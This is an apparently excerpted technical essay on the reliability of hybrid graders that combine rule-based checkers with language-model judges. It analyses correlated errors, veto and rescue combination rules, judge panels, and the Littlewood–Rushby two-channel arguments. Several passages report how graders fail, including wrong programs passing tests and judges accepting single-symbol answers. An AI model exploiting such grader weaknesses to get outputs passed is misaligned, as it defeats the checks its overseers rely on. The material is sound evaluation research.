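| Bad, ordinary | 320 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The checker wrongly rejects 75% of the hard good outputs and the judge 50%, so if their mistakes were independent, they would share 120 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 45 errors. The same calculation gives 80 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32 for the hard bad outputs. Phi is zero or undefined within each row, but 0.56 or 0.50 within each class.

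Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both versions come from the same development process, so both have the same difficulty function. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, allow two processes with separate functions θ_A and θ_B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one process are easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would.

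The possibility of negatively correlated errors is the best theoretical reason to pair a program with a language model. Suppose half of the 600 good cancellation reports give their figures as fractions, which the checker often can't parse but the judge reads easily. The other half use percentages but explain the cancellations so briefly that the judge often rejects them. If the checker wrongly rejects 28% of the first half and 2% of the second, and the judge 2% and 18%, their totals are still 90 and 60, but they share about 3 errors instead of the 9 expected under independence, and phi is −0.10. Only measurement can show whether real checkers and judges have such complementary weaknesses.

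### Testing for correlation beyond difficulty

If hard outputs explain the shared errors, replacing the judge with another model may not help unless the new model finds different outputs hard. If something else explains them, such as a faulty reference answer that both components use, the developer may be able to remove the cause. A permutation test can help separate these cases:

1. Sort the outputs into groups, or strata, with the same expert verdict and similar difficulty.
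2. Within each stratum, shuffle the judge's errors among the outputs. This preserves both components' error rates in the stratum but breaks any other link between their errors.
3. Count the shared errors, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
4. Compare the actual count with the shuffled counts.

In the example, the checker and judge share 77 errors. The average after shuffling would be only 17 if we shuffled within the good and bad outputs, but 77 if we shuffled within the four rows of the difficulty table, so those rows account for all of the correlation.

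Difficulty must be measured without using the checker's or the judge's errors. If the developer calls an output hard because both got it wrong, difficulty will always explain the correlation. Disagreement among experts, the type of task or the success rate of other systems would be a better measure.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used this test on nine language models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli sorted the items into three strata by difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed. The average phi between pairs of judges was 0.391, compared with 0.06 after shuffling, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to the actual average.

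The human labels also support this conclusion. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the human annotations. For any given item, these draws are independent, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so any correlation between them comes from differences in difficulty between items. The published figures for three data sets imply correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the models.

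An item that is easy for people may still be difficult for models. All 100 people might agree on an item containing a phrase that most models misread. That item is difficult in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, because a randomly chosen model would probably fail on it. The test therefore shows that human disagreement doesn't explain the correlation, but it doesn't show whether the models share a misconception about particular items or some other weakness. The three strata are also coarse, so difficulty can vary within each of them.

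### Pairs of model judges

Studies of judge panels often convert the average phi into an effective number of votes. If *k* judges have equal error rates and every pair has the same correlation φ, the variance of their average error is [1 + (*k* − 1)φ] / *k* times that of a single judge. The effective number is the number of independent judges that would have the same variance:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

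Kohli's nine judges, with an average phi of 0.391, are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average phi could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges is less than one.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The two pairs of models from the same family had phi values of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The highest value, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average from 0.39 to 0.46. Some of this correlation may come from debatable labels, since a majority label can be wrong or arbitrary where people disagree. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

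Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation among smaller models. They created ten judges by giving each of five open-weight models two styles of prompt, and had each judge choose the better of two responses. On 1,133 pairs, the average correlation was 0.206, which makes the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. They caution that this number describes a loss of information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

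More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the average correlation (phi) between their errors was 0.56. Between a frontier model and a small model, the average was only 0.07. Part of that difference arises because phi has a lower maximum when two judges have different error rates. The six frontier judges in the study were wrong on about 11% of pairs and the small ones on about 34%, which limits phi between them to about 0.49. The observed 0.07 is still well below that limit, so the two groups seem to fail on largely different items.

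Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by the small models' performance. The correlation among frontier judges barely changed on one data set (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But frontier and small models may find different items hard, so this adjustment can't rule out difficulty as the cause of the correlation.

### Language models and decision models

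*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges with different designs make different mistakes. It compared three language-model judges with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on data sets with human ratings. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven data sets and checked whether each of the three judges gave the same wrong answer. The judges did so in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). Some agreement is expected, because judges that tend to rate too low will often give the same wrong low rating. They therefore calculated how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other outputs with the same criterion and human rating. These rates predict agreement in 50.3% of verdicts. Like Vacek's model, the comparison holds the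 correct answer fixed, so a shared bias toward low ratings isn't counted as a link between errors on particular outputs.

The judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. The exception was ELLIPSE, a set of essays by language learners, where the judges repeated the Decider's errors no more often than expected. They were still wrong on all 36 verdicts there, but in 20 of them they rated the essay even lower than the Decider had. Those 20 don't count as repeated errors by this measure, but they would all count as shared errors under a pass/fail grader with a threshold above all of these ratings.

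The excess over the expected rate was 46 percentage points for Jev's confident errors, but over all its errors it was 19 to 34 points on six data sets and 9 points on ELLIPSE, so the confident errors aren't typical. The human raters also disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several raters, so some of these "errors" may be defensible answers.

Jev and the Decider differ from language-model judges in what they return, but like them, they are trained models. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the Decider is a fine-tuned language model and that a model related to one of the three judges labeled some of its training data. Jev's developer doesn't disclose its training data. The results show that a different output format doesn't guarantee different errors, but they don't cover components that involve no training.

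### Programs and model judges

The best evidence on a human-written checker comes from the mathematics study by Huang and colleagues described earlier. Their published recall figures on DeepscaleR are enough to estimate phi among good answers for one checker and three small judges. The checker wrongly rejected 6.5% of good answers.

| Judge | Good answers the judge rejects | Good answers both reject | Estimated phi |
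|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 2.7% | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.6% | 3.2% | 0.17 |

If their errors were independent of the checker's, these judges would have wrongly rejected the same good answers as the checker in 0.3%, 0.4% and 1.5% of cases. All three overlaps are larger than that. For two of the judges, the correlation is as high as in the judge panels, even though the checker is ordinary code. A likely cause is that answers in an unusual form are hard for both string matching and small models. Mistakes in the GPT-4o labels used as ground truth may also have inflated the overlap. The figures are not useful for bad answers, because the checker accepted almost none of them.

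The table also shows why phi shouldn't replace the count. Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model give the rescue rule the same recall, but their phi values are 0.54 and 0.17 because the DeepSeek model also makes many errors that the checker doesn't.

Models can also write the checker. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short Python programs for each search topic. Each program grades a passage's relevance from 0 to 3, mostly by looking for words and phrases. The final grade is the average of the three, rounded down. Agichtein and colleagues compared these programs with a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge, a second set of programs whose writer had seen 16 human grades per topic, and a trained classifier. Professional assessors supplied the reference grades for 7,402 passages.

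| Method | Off by two or more grades | Passages where only this method is that far off |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 7.7% | 226 |
| Programs written with 16 human grades | 5.6% | 91 |
| Sonnet judge | 5.3% | 130 |
| Classifier | 17.0% | 884 |

The study doesn't report how many large errors the original programs and the judge share, but its other counts limit the possible range. The programs made about 570 large errors and the judge about 392. All four methods made large errors on the same 47 passages, so the programs and the judge share at least 47. They share at most 262, because only the judge made the other 130 of its errors. If their errors were independent, they would share about 30. Phi, pooled over all grades, is therefore between 0.04 and 0.52. The judge avoided more than half of the programs' large errors, so a judge could correct many of them, but the correlation could still be substantial.

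Two cases fit Littlewood and Miller's model, in which different inputs are hard for each method. For a question about what cold bridging is, every program looked for phrases such as "thermal bridge". One relevant passage explained the idea without using any of them, so the programs gave it 0, while the judge correctly gave it 2. For a question about the name of a baby nurse, the judge gave 2 to a passage saying that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", while the programs correctly gave it 0.

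### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Under the veto rule, the judge helps only if it can recognize the checker's false accepts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured this ability on programs that small models wrote for MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs passed those tests. Two frontier models read the programs without running them and scored how likely each was to be correct.

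Zhang reports AUC, the probability that a correct program gets a higher score than a wrong one when both passed the tests. Guessing gives 0.5. On programs from two families of small models, GPT-5.6 reached 0.959 and 0.958, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 0.902 and 0.885, and program length alone gave 0.672 and 0.634. GPT-5.6 had previously reviewed the study's code repository, so its AUCs may be inflated.

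To compare this with the constructed example, we can calculate an AUC for the judge's pass/fail verdicts, which is the average of the share of good outputs it accepts and the share of bad outputs it rejects. Over all 1,000 outputs, the AUC is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. On the 550 outputs that the checker accepts, it is (0.971 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.59, because the judge misses most of the checker's false accepts. If the judge's and checker's errors were uncorrelated, it would be 0.85 there too. Zhang's judges did much better than 0.59 on the outputs that the tests accepted, which suggests that few of their errors coincided with the tests' false accepts. Zhang didn't report how the judges scored programs that the tests rejected, so we can't calculate phi.

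The same judges did much worse on programs written by frontier models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUC for its own programs was 0.617, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro's was 0.639. Self-preference doesn't seem to explain this, because the two models' AUCs were similarly low when they graded each other's programs. Errors by stronger models may be harder to notice. Even these low AUCs may overstate how well the judges detect errors, since most of the wrong programs came from problems with no correct program to compare them with. A judge could score above 0.5 by recognizing which problems tend to have false passes, without finding a fault in any particular program.

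A developer therefore can't treat the correlation as a fixed property of the checker and the judge. With the same kind of tests and the same judge, it could be low for outputs from a weak system and high for outputs from a strong one.

### What judge panels can predict

The effective number of votes doesn't carry over well to a hybrid grader. For two components with a phi of 0.50, the formula gives 1.33 votes. It assumes that the components have equal error rates and that the grader averages their votes, and it treats false accepts and false rejects alike. It therefore gives 1.33 for both the veto rule and the rescue rule, although the two rules produce different errors from the same verdicts.

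The correlation between judges in a panel is also a poor guide to the correlation between a judge and a hand-written checker. Judges in a panel process the same text in a similar way and may have been trained on similar data. A hand-written checker's errors come from narrow rules and incomplete tests, which may not affect a judge at all, although the judge may fail for a related reason. In the mathematics study, estimates for the same checker ranged from 0.17 to 0.54 depending on the judge. Panel studies therefore give developers good reason to measure the correlation, but the figures from those studies can't replace that measurement.

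A model-written checker may behave more like a second judge. As the previous section noted, tests and judgments from the same model can share a mistake. The checker can also share a misinterpretation with a judge that uses a different model, because the model that writes the checker must first interpret the criterion, and the code then applies that interpretation to every output.

Agichtein and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the errors are correlated. On one collection, the programs gave the lowest grade to 26% of the passages that assessors had given the highest, and the Sonnet judge did the same to 24%. The programs' writer and the judge had worked from the same guidelines. When the writer also saw 16 human grades for each topic, the programs' share fell to about 1%. The guidelines may therefore have led the writer and the judge to the same mistake about the boundaries between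 grades. But the similar rates don't prove that the programs and the judge failed on the same passages, and on the next year's collection the rates were further apart, at 28% and 17%.

The errors also depended on the writer. Programs by Claude Opus 5.5 graded slightly too high on average, whereas programs by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B graded too low. Averaging more than three programs by the same writer helped little. Disagreement among a topic's three programs didn't indicate whether they graded that topic badly. One would expect this if the programs shared their writer's mistakes.

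Still, a model-written program can fail in ways that the model itself would not. The programs that searched for "thermal bridge" missed a passage that a language model could easily understand. A developer could measure how much of the error correlation comes from the checker's writer by keeping the judge fixed and comparing three checkers, one written by the judge's model, one by an unrelated model and one by an engineer. If phi is highest for the checker written by the judge's model, after allowing for the different error rates, the shared interpretation is probably responsible. None of these studies made that comparison.

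## When the combination is no more reliable than one of its parts

Whether a hybrid grader is more reliable than its parts depends on the combination rule, the share of outputs that are good and how serious each kind of error is, as well as on how strongly the parts' errors are correlated. Medical statisticians face the same problem when doctors give a patient two tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) credits Hershey and colleagues with showing in the 1980s that a further test can make the overall diagnosis worse.

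### Three yardsticks

A developer who calls a hybrid "no more reliable" could be comparing it with any of these:

- The better component. If the hybrid makes at least as many errors as this one, the developer could drop the other component without losing reliability.
- The worse component. If the hybrid makes more errors than this one, either component would do better alone.
- Independent errors. This is the number of errors the same rule would make if both components kept their error rates but failed independently. The difference shows the effect of correlation, but not whether the hybrid is worth using.

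| Grader | Errors if independent | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | – | 130 |
| Judge alone | – | 140 |
| Veto rule | 149 | 137 |
| Rescue rule | 121 | 133 |

In the constructed example, both rules make fewer errors than the worse component and more than the better one. The veto rule makes 12 fewer errors than expected if the components erred independently, and the rescue rule makes 12 more. But the rescue rule makes fewer errors in total, so a developer who looked only at the comparison with independence would choose the wrong rule.

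With independent errors, the veto rule would make 149 errors, more than either component alone. A combination can therefore be less reliable than its parts even without correlated errors, and here correlation improves the veto rule. In other cases, a combination does poorly compared with both independent errors and its best component. Kohli's nine-judge panel fell 8 to 22 points short of independent voting and never beat its best member by more than 0.2 points.

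### Where correlation helps and where it hurts

Under the veto rule, a bad output passes only if both components fail, but a good output is lost if either one fails. The rescue rule reverses this. Let *a* be the checker's error rate within a class, *b* the judge's, and ε the conditional covariance from the previous section. Both components fail with probability *ab* + ε, and at least one fails with probability *a* + *b* − *ab* − ε. The hybrid's error rates are then:

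| Rule | False-accept rate (values for bad outputs) | False-reject rate (values for good outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | *ab* + ε | *a* + *b* − *ab* − ε |
| Rescue | *a* + *b* − *ab* − ε | *ab* + ε |

A positive covariance raises the error rate where both parts must fail to cause an error and lowers it by the same amount where one failure is enough. In the example, ε is 0.06 in both classes, which adds 400 × 0.06 = 24 shared false accepts and 600 × 0.06 = 36 shared false rejects compared with independent errors. The veto rule therefore makes 24 more false accepts but 36 fewer false rejects, and its total falls from 149 to 137. The rescue rule makes 24 fewer false accepts but 36 more false rejects, and its total rises from 121 to 133.

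*Meta-analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests with an imperfect gold standard* (Cerullo, Jones and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formulas for medical tests, where the veto rule is called "believe the negatives" and the rescue rule "believe the positives". It combines 11 studies of a questionnaire and a blood test for clots in the leg, with 4,096 patients. Allowing the two tests to be correlated raised the model's estimate of the false-positive rate from 17% to 26% for the rule that requires both tests to be positive, and lowered it from 67% to 59% for the rule that requires at least one.

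Negative correlation has the opposite effect. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of antibody and PCR tests for COVID-19. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then a PCR test, which detects the virus itself, is likely to be negative. Each test can find infections that the other misses, so accepting a positive from either test works better than it would if the tests were independent, and requiring both to be positive works worse.

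The component error rates also set limits on the hybrid, whatever the correlation. The probability that both components fail can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *b* or be below *a* + *b* − 1. The probability that at least one fails can't be below the larger of *a* and *b* or exceed *a* + *b*.

| Error rate | Lowest possible | If independent | Actual | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, false accepts | 0% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
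| Veto, false rejects | 15% | 23.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Rescue, false accepts | 20% | 28% | 22% | 30% |
| Rescue, false rejects | 0% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 10% |

Each rule is therefore at least as good as the better component on one kind of error, and at least as bad as the worse component on the other.

These limits are useful when one component might fail. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the graders used for training, reports that answers consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase raised the false-accept rate of the model judge Llama-3-70B to 80.6% on average. If the judge in the example accepted 80% of the 400 bad outputs, the rescue rule would pass at least 320 of them, while the veto rule would pass at most 40. The review also reports the opposite weakness in AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. With that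 model as the judge, a veto rule would reject at least 39.2% of correct answers, while a rescue rule would add at most two percentage points to the checker's false-accept rate.

### Longer chains of vetoes

Some graders apply a veto several times. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, counts a run as successful only if the outcome is right, the rule checks pass and the judge approves the process. The judge, in turn, fails the run if any of its individual findings is a fail. Suppose a judge reports ten findings on a good run and each has a 2% chance of being a wrong fail. The judge would reject about 18% of good runs if these errors were independent, but only 2% if they always occurred together.

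*HALLMARK* (2026), a paper on detecting fabricated citations, found that a language model with five database lookups tended to flag a citation as soon as any one database had no match, even if that database didn't cover the field. The model caught 97–99% of fabricated citations but wrongly flagged 43–48% of real ones, while a conservative rule-based tool caught 82% and wrongly flagged 5%. In a separate test with the same databases and matching method, changing only the rule for combining the lookups changed the false-flag rate about fifteenfold.

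Independence also becomes a less realistic assumption as the chain grows. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends the idea of varying difficulty to *k* verifiers that must all accept. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of getting past a verifier, so it passes all *k* with probability α*ᵏ*. Unless every wrong answer is equally hard to catch, the average of this probability over wrong answers, E[α*ᵏ*], is larger than the (E[α])*ᵏ* expected under independence. The answers that get past the early verifiers are mostly the hard ones, so later verifiers catch a smaller share of them.

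In Han's numerical example, half of the answers are correct, and each verifier accepts all of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The correlation between two verifiers' false accepts is 0.3. With five verifiers, 4.7% of the answers that all of them accept are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if their errors were independent. If a tenth of the wrong answers pass every verifier, at least 9.1% of accepted answers will be wrong, however many verifiers the developer adds.

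When verifiers also reject correct answers, adding another can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. The new verifier raises that share only if, among the answers the earlier ones accepted, it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The judge in the constructed example meets this condition, so the veto rule raises precision from 92.7% to 93.9%. But the rule still makes seven more errors than the checker alone because it rejects more good outputs, which Han's measure doesn't count. Leaving them out is reasonable for a system that can keep generating answers until one passes, but not for a benchmark that reports how often an agent succeeds. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

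### Nested verdicts

Two components' verdicts are nested if one component accepts every output that the other accepts. Suppose the judge accepts every output that the checker accepts. The veto rule, which accepts an output only if both components do, then gives the same verdicts as the checker. The rescue rule, which accepts an output if either component does, gives the same verdicts as the judge. If instead the checker accepts every output that the judge accepts, the veto rule matches the judge and the rescue rule matches the checker.

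The error rates in the constructed example allow this:

| | Both accept | Only the judge accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 510 | 30 | 60 |
| Bad outputs | 40 | 40 | 320 |

The veto rule would make 130 errors, the same as the checker alone, and the rescue rule would make 140, the same as the judge alone. When the verdicts are nested, neither rule can beat the better component, and one of the two only matches the worse one. Phi would reach its maximum possible value in both classes, but that is only 0.79 among good outputs and 0.67 among bad ones. A developer who saw these values might wrongly conclude that each component still added something to the other.

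The example's actual table is close to nested, because the judge accepts 527 of the 550 outputs that the checker accepts. The veto rule differs from the checker only on the other 23 outputs, and the rescue rule differs from the judge only on those same 23. In both comparisons, the error totals differ by only seven.

A developer can detect nesting without expert labels by counting the outputs that only the checker accepts and the outputs that only the judge accepts. If either count is close to zero, each rule nearly reproduces one of the components. The counts require judge verdicts on at least a sample of the outputs the checker accepts. A judge that always defers to a passing test result would also produce nested verdicts.

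Fanshawe and colleagues describe a case of partial nesting. They analyzed a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice, counting a patient as positive if either result was positive. The first test found nine of the ten cancers and wrongly flagged 129 of the other 1,299 patients. The second found eight of the same nine cancers and wrongly flagged 48 more patients. The combination therefore found no additional cancers, although a calculation that assumed independence had predicted a rise in sensitivity from 90% to 99%. Ten cancers are too few to conclude that a repeat test never helps.

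A hybrid with nested verdicts may still be worth using because it makes fewer judge calls. If the judge accepts everything the checker accepts, a rescue rule gives the same grades as the judge alone, but in the example it needs 450 calls instead of 1,000.

### The best rule that two verdicts allow

Veto and rescue are two of 16 possible rules. Two pass/fail verdicts sort outputs into four cells, and a rule assigns a grade to each cell, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules. Because every output in a cell gets the same grade, a cell that mixes outputs that should pass with outputs that should fail always produces errors, at least as many as the smaller group. The rule with the fewest errors gives each cell the grade that most of its outputs should get.

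| Verdicts | Good | Bad | Best grade | Checker's verdict | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 495 | 32 | accept | accept | 32 |
| Only the checker accepts | 15 | 8 | accept | accept | 8 |
| Only the judge accepts | 45 | 48 | reject | reject | 45 |
| Both reject | 45 | 312 | reject | reject | 45 |

The best possible rule that uses only these two verdicts makes 130 errors. Its grade matches the checker's verdict in every cell, so no such rule can beat the checker. The same is true of any component whose verdict matches the majority in every cell. Choosing grades at random within a cell doesn't help, because the expected number of errors lies between the numbers for always accepting and always rejecting.

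If the components' errors were independent, the cell of outputs that only the judge accepts would contain 81 good outputs and 72 bad ones. The best rule would then be the rescue rule, which accepts that cell and makes 121 errors. With the correlation, the cell contains 45 good outputs and 48 bad ones. The majority changes only in this cell, and by a margin of just three outputs, but that is enough to remove the judge's value.

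*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) shows what happens when a rule goes against the majority. The study combined a language model with a smaller classifier to decide whether scientific evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. When the two disagreed, the language model was right 76% to 78% of the time and the classifier 12% to 14%. The researchers nevertheless tried a conservative rule that depended on agreement between the two:

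| Language model | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct verdicts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral | 77 | 178 |

For all three models, the combination did worse than the language model alone. Always following the language model when the two disagreed would have avoided this loss, though it would also have made the classifier irrelevant. A better rule might exist if the classifier is usually right in some particular kind of disagreement, but the overall percentages aren't enough to tell whether it is.

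The study also calculates how well the system would do if it picked the correct verifier whenever at least one was right. This is an upper limit, since it requires knowing the answer in advance. In the constructed example, the same calculation leaves only the 77 shared errors. No rule based on the verdicts alone can get below 130 errors, so removing the other 53 would require more information about each output.

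### When one kind of error costs more

So far, false accepts and false rejects have counted equally. Suppose a false accept costs *c* times as much as a false reject. It is then worth accepting a cell only if it contains more than *c* good outputs for every bad one. The ratio of good to bad outputs is 15.5 where both components accept, 1.88 where only the checker does, 0.94 where only the judge does and 0.14 where both reject. The best rule therefore changes each time *c* passes one of these values:

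| Cost of a false accept, in false rejects | Best rule |
|---|---|
| below 0.14 | accept everything |
| 0.14 to 0.94 | rescue rule |
| 0.94 to 1.88 | checker alone |
| 1.88 to 15.5 | veto rule |
| above 15.5 | reject everything |

The checker is unbeatable only over a fairly narrow range of relative weights for false accepts and false rejects. If a false accept counts three times as much as a false reject, the checker's weighted error total is 3 × 40 + 90 = 210, more than the veto rule's 3 × 32 + 105 = 201. The judge alone is never the best choice, because it accepts the cell with the lower ratio (0.94) and rejects the one with the higher ratio (1.88).

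Whether correlation is harmful also depends on *c*, the weight of a false accept relative to a false reject. Under the veto rule, correlation adds 24 false accepts and removes 36 false rejects, so it helps only if *c* is below 1.5. With *c* at 3, it raises the weighted error total from 165 to 201.

Changing the share of good outputs has the same effect as changing how much each type of error counts. If only 400 of the 1,000 outputs were good and the error rates stayed the same, the veto rule would make 118 errors and the checker 120. A hybrid that is no more reliable than its checker when grading a strong agent could therefore be more reliable when grading a weaker one, provided that the components' error rates and the correlation between their errors don't change with the agent.

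### Pairing a complex component with a simple one

Littlewood, who had helped develop the theory of correlated software failures, later found a case in which the correlation need not be known. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to use that possibility.

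Their system corresponds to a veto rule, since either component can stop a bad output. Failing to shut down the reactor in an emergency is like a false accept, and an unnecessary shutdown is like a false reject. Let the judge be the complex component and the checker the simple one. Let *p*_J be the judge's false-accept rate and *p*_C the probability that the checker is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one bad output it would accept. The argument then has three steps:

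1. A bad output passes only if both components accept it, which can't happen if the checker is perfect. The probability that it passes is therefore at most the probability that the judge accepts it and the checker is imperfect.
2. Whether the checker is imperfect is a fact about the whole program and doesn't vary between outputs. Learning that it is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether the judge will fail on this particular output.
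3. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, so the false-accept rate is at most *p*_J × *p*_C.

For two ordinary components, the corresponding formula includes the covariance of their difficulty functions, which is hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby avoid estimating it by assuming the worst case, in which an imperfect checker fails whenever the judge does. If the judge accepts 20% of bad outputs and there is a 10% chance that the checker is imperfect, the chance that both accept a bad output is at most 2%.

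This doesn't help with the checker in the constructed example. It has already accepted 40 bad outputs, so it is certainly imperfect and *p*_C is 1. The limit is then the judge's own rate of 20%, whereas the joint table gives 8%. If a checker were perfect in this sense, a judge with a veto could only add false rejects, so the judge is useful only because the checker might not be perfect.

The multiplication also assumes that the developer knows both probabilities. If the developer is unsure of them, their beliefs about the two may depend on each other, a problem that Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer misread the task. If so, *p*_J is 0.35 and *p*_C is 0.9. If not, they are 0.05 and 0.1. The averages, 0.2 and 0.5, multiply to 10%, but the average of the two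 products is 16%.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by assigning a probability *C* to both components sharing a fault, and assuming that the system always fails in that case. The limit becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_J × *p*_C, where *p*_J and *p*_C are now conditional on there being no shared fault. For a nuclear system they suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for the complex component and 10⁻² for the simple one, so the shared fault accounts for half of the total. In a hybrid grader, it could account for most of it. If there is a 10% chance that the checker and judge share a misreading, and *p*_J is 0.2 and *p*_C is 0.1, the limit is 11.8%, of which 10 percentage points come from the shared misreading.

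They regard a 2005 fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 as a failure of this kind. Two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had an independent low-fuel warning, but another computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. One mistaken idea of how to judge whether those computers were healthy had disabled both the fuel control and the warning.

### Perfect for the wrong criterion

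A checker can be perfect for the criterion its developer wrote down but not for the one the expert uses. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests this kind of program on financial statements with deliberately inserted errors. The program checks 15 accounting relationships, for example that assets equal liabilities plus equity. It never rejected a correct statement, although this was guaranteed because the correct statements satisfied all 15 relationships by construction. But even at its strictest setting, it caught only 52.8% of the inserted errors:

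| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency between linked statements | 100% |
| Wrong magnitude | 32% |
| Arithmetic error | 31% |
| Wrong year-over-year figure | 14.2% |

The program accepts 47.2% of bad statements, even if it is "perfect" in the sense that it checks its 15 relationships correctly. Setting *p*_C to zero on that basis would make the formula wrongly predict that no bad statement ever passes a veto rule. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of bad statements. The hybrid would accept 9.4% if the errors were independent, and up to 20% if everything the judge missed was also something the program doesn't check. The hybrid's error rate therefore depends on the covariance, just as it does with two ordinary components.

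Littlewood and Rushby anticipate this problem, and warn that a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties it monitors. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines flight treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and the readings were real, but the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays. A property such as roll rate indicates faults better in some situations than in others, so Littlewood and Rushby argue that it should have a reliability, like an ordinary component, and can't be included in the claim that the monitor is perfect.

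Under a veto rule, the argument still guarantees that no inconsistency between linked statements would pass, however poor the judge. The hybrid catches errors that the checker doesn't cover only as often as the judge does. If a checker catches every bad output that violates its rules and accepts all others, the hybrid's false-accept rate is the share of bad outputs that satisfy the rules, multiplied by the judge's false-accept rate on those outputs. For the cancellation reports, a developer could prove that the script never passes a wrong percentage, but would still need expert labels to learn how often the judge passes a wrong explanation.

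### Graded scores

Two outputs can get the same verdicts from the checker and the judge but deserve opposite grades. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was more permissive than rule-based math checkers. It accepted answers that used different symbols for the same family of solutions, but also answers that gave only part of the required set. If the checker rejects both kinds, they get the same pair of verdicts, and no rule based only on those pass/fail verdicts can separate them.

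The judge's score might reduce errors even when combining the two verdicts does not. In the constructed example, the checker rejects and the judge accepts 45 good outputs and 48 bad ones. Suppose the judge gives a score of at least 0.8 to 30 of these good outputs and 12 of the bad ones, and lower scores to the rest. A rule that accepts whatever the checker accepts, plus any output with a score of at least 0.8, corrects 30 false rejects and adds 12 false accepts. Total errors fall from 130 to 112, fewer than any rule based on the two verdicts alone can achieve.

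Splitting a cell by score cannot increase the minimum number of errors, because the developer could still give both parts the same grade. It reduces the minimum only if most outputs are good in one part and bad in the other. A score unrelated to quality within this cell would leave the minimum total at 130, even if it separated good and bad outputs well elsewhere. In *R2E-Gym*, described earlier, the model's graded score helped the hybrid beat both of its components.

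The judge score needed for a pass should usually depend on the checker's verdict. The weighted sum described in the first section can work this way, but its weight and threshold together determine the cutoff for each verdict. A developer has more flexibility when choosing the two cutoffs directly.

### Abstaining when the components disagree

When its components disagree, a hybrid can also abstain and send the output to an expert. In the example, they disagree on 116 outputs. If the expert graded all of these, only the 77 shared errors would remain, compared with 130 for the checker alone. Reviewing 116 outputs chosen at random would remove about 15 of the checker's errors.

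Correlated errors always weaken this approach. The components agree on 884 outputs, and 8.7% of those shared grades are wrong. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 764 outputs, and 2.2% of the shared grades would be wrong. Correlation therefore leaves fewer cases for the expert but makes agreement weaker evidence that a grade is right.

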